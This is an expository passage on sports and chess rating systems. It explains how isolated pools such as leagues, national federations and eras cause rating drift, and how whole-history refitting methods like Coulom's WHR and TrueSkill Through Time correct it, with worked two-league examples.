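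The resulting list after the 2026 World Cup has the same top four as FIFA's, but places Mexico, Japan and the United States lower. Mexico and the United States are lower partly because they hosted the tournament with Canada and FIFA's formula doesn't adjust for home advantage. It is less clear that Japan's lower place is an improvement, because Japanese clubs have often done better than the same model predicted.

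In chess, many national federations keep their own rating lists alongside FIDE's. A national rating of 1800 and a FIDE rating of 1800 are on different scales, even if both lists use Elo's formula. A federation can convert between them by comparing players who hold both ratings. But those players tend to be stronger and travel more than others, so the conversion is least reliable for the club players who most need it.

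Ratings within FIDE's list can also drift apart between countries. In a country with many improving juniors and few foreign visitors, ratings will slowly deflate because the juniors take points from other local players. Suppose the country's players have become 40 points underrated. When one rated 1800 meets a foreign opponent also rated 1800, the forecast is 0.50 but the true expected score is 0.56. Players who travel will gain points and lose some of them to opponents at home, but as with the two champions, the correction reaches everyone else only slowly. FIDE's one-time rating increase for lower-rated players in 2024 applied the same rule in every country, so it could not correct these differences.

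### Refitting the past when linking matches arrive

Elo uses each result only once. Suppose P beats Q in January, when both are rated 1500 in an isolated pool. In June, Q enters an international tournament and plays like a 1700 player. Elo raises Q's rating, but P's stays the same until P plays again, even though P's January win now looks much more impressive.

Whole-history rating, which Rémi Coulom published in 2008 and tested on online Go games, reconsiders the January result. It estimates a curve for each player, with a separate rating for every day on which they played, and chooses all the curves together to maximise

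Σ ln P(result) − Σ (change in rating)² / (2w²Δt)

The first sum runs over all matches and uses the Bradley–Terry win probability, so it rewards curves that fit the results. The second runs over each player's successive playing days and penalises sudden jumps, where Δt is the time between those days and w sets how fast strength usually changes. The model also includes a mild assumption about each player's first rating.

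Suppose each North team plays one South team with the same rating, and North wins eight of the ten matches. At K = 20, Elo raises North's average by 6 points and lowers South's by 6, so it forecasts a 0.52 chance of a North win in the next such match. A refit can move a whole league, because raising every North rating by the same amount in every past season changes no domestic forecast and adds no jumps to any curve. Only the starting assumption limits the shift. If that assumption lets the gap between leagues vary with a standard deviation of 150 points, the refit puts North 140 points ahead and forecasts 0.69, still below the true probability of 0.76.

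The forecast depends heavily on the assumed starting ratings. If each team's first rating varies independently around 1500 with a standard deviation of 200 points, the averages of two ten-team leagues should differ by only about 89 points. The same ten results then produce a gap of 84 points and a forecast of 0.62. Anyone refitting ratings across separate leagues should therefore include a starting level for each league, as Shelopugin and Sirotkin do.

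TrueSkill Through Time applies the same idea to TrueSkill. Dangauthier and the three designers of TrueSkill published it in 2007 and used it to compare chess players across 150 years. Each player has a separate bell curve for every year, linked to the years before and after. Ordinary TrueSkill only passes information forwards in time, but this method passes it forwards and then backwards, and repeats this until the estimates stop changing. It also gives the uncertainty in each year directly, unlike Coulom's method, which finds the single most probable skill history for each player.

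Chess players from different eras form pools that rarely meet. Players active in 1900 and 1950 never faced each other at their best, so comparing them depends on a chain of players whose careers overlapped. The comparison also depends on how the skill of those linking players changed with age, which makes it weakest between distant eras.

Refitting takes more computing, and shortcuts can lose much of the benefit. Coulom's method adjusts one player's whole rating curve at a time while holding everyone else's fixed. After a new match, a site can save time by adjusting only the two players involved, but the ratings in the rest of their pools then stay the same. Even a full refit needs many rounds to shift a weakly connected league, because each player's rating can't move far until the opponents' ratings have moved too. Adjusting one level shared by all players in a league avoids this delay.

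Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti compare their error guarantee for Elo with published guarantees for fitting all results at once. The guarantees are about equally good for well-connected schedules, but when few matches link the groups, the best one for fitting all results at once can be much better. These guarantees are only upper limits on the error, so they don't prove that fitting all results at once always forecasts better, but they are consistent with the two-league example.

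A Kalman filter that kept all the covariances between players could also adjust a whole league's ratings after one match against another league, without revisiting old results. Szczecinski and Tihon found almost no benefit from those covariances in their simulations, but they paired players at random. The covariances should matter much more when leagues are separate, because teams in the same league tend to be overrated or underrated together.

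Refitted rating histories are unsuitable for testing past forecasts, because the ratings for January already reflect results from June. A fair test requires refitting the ratings before each match, or each week of matches, using only earlier results.
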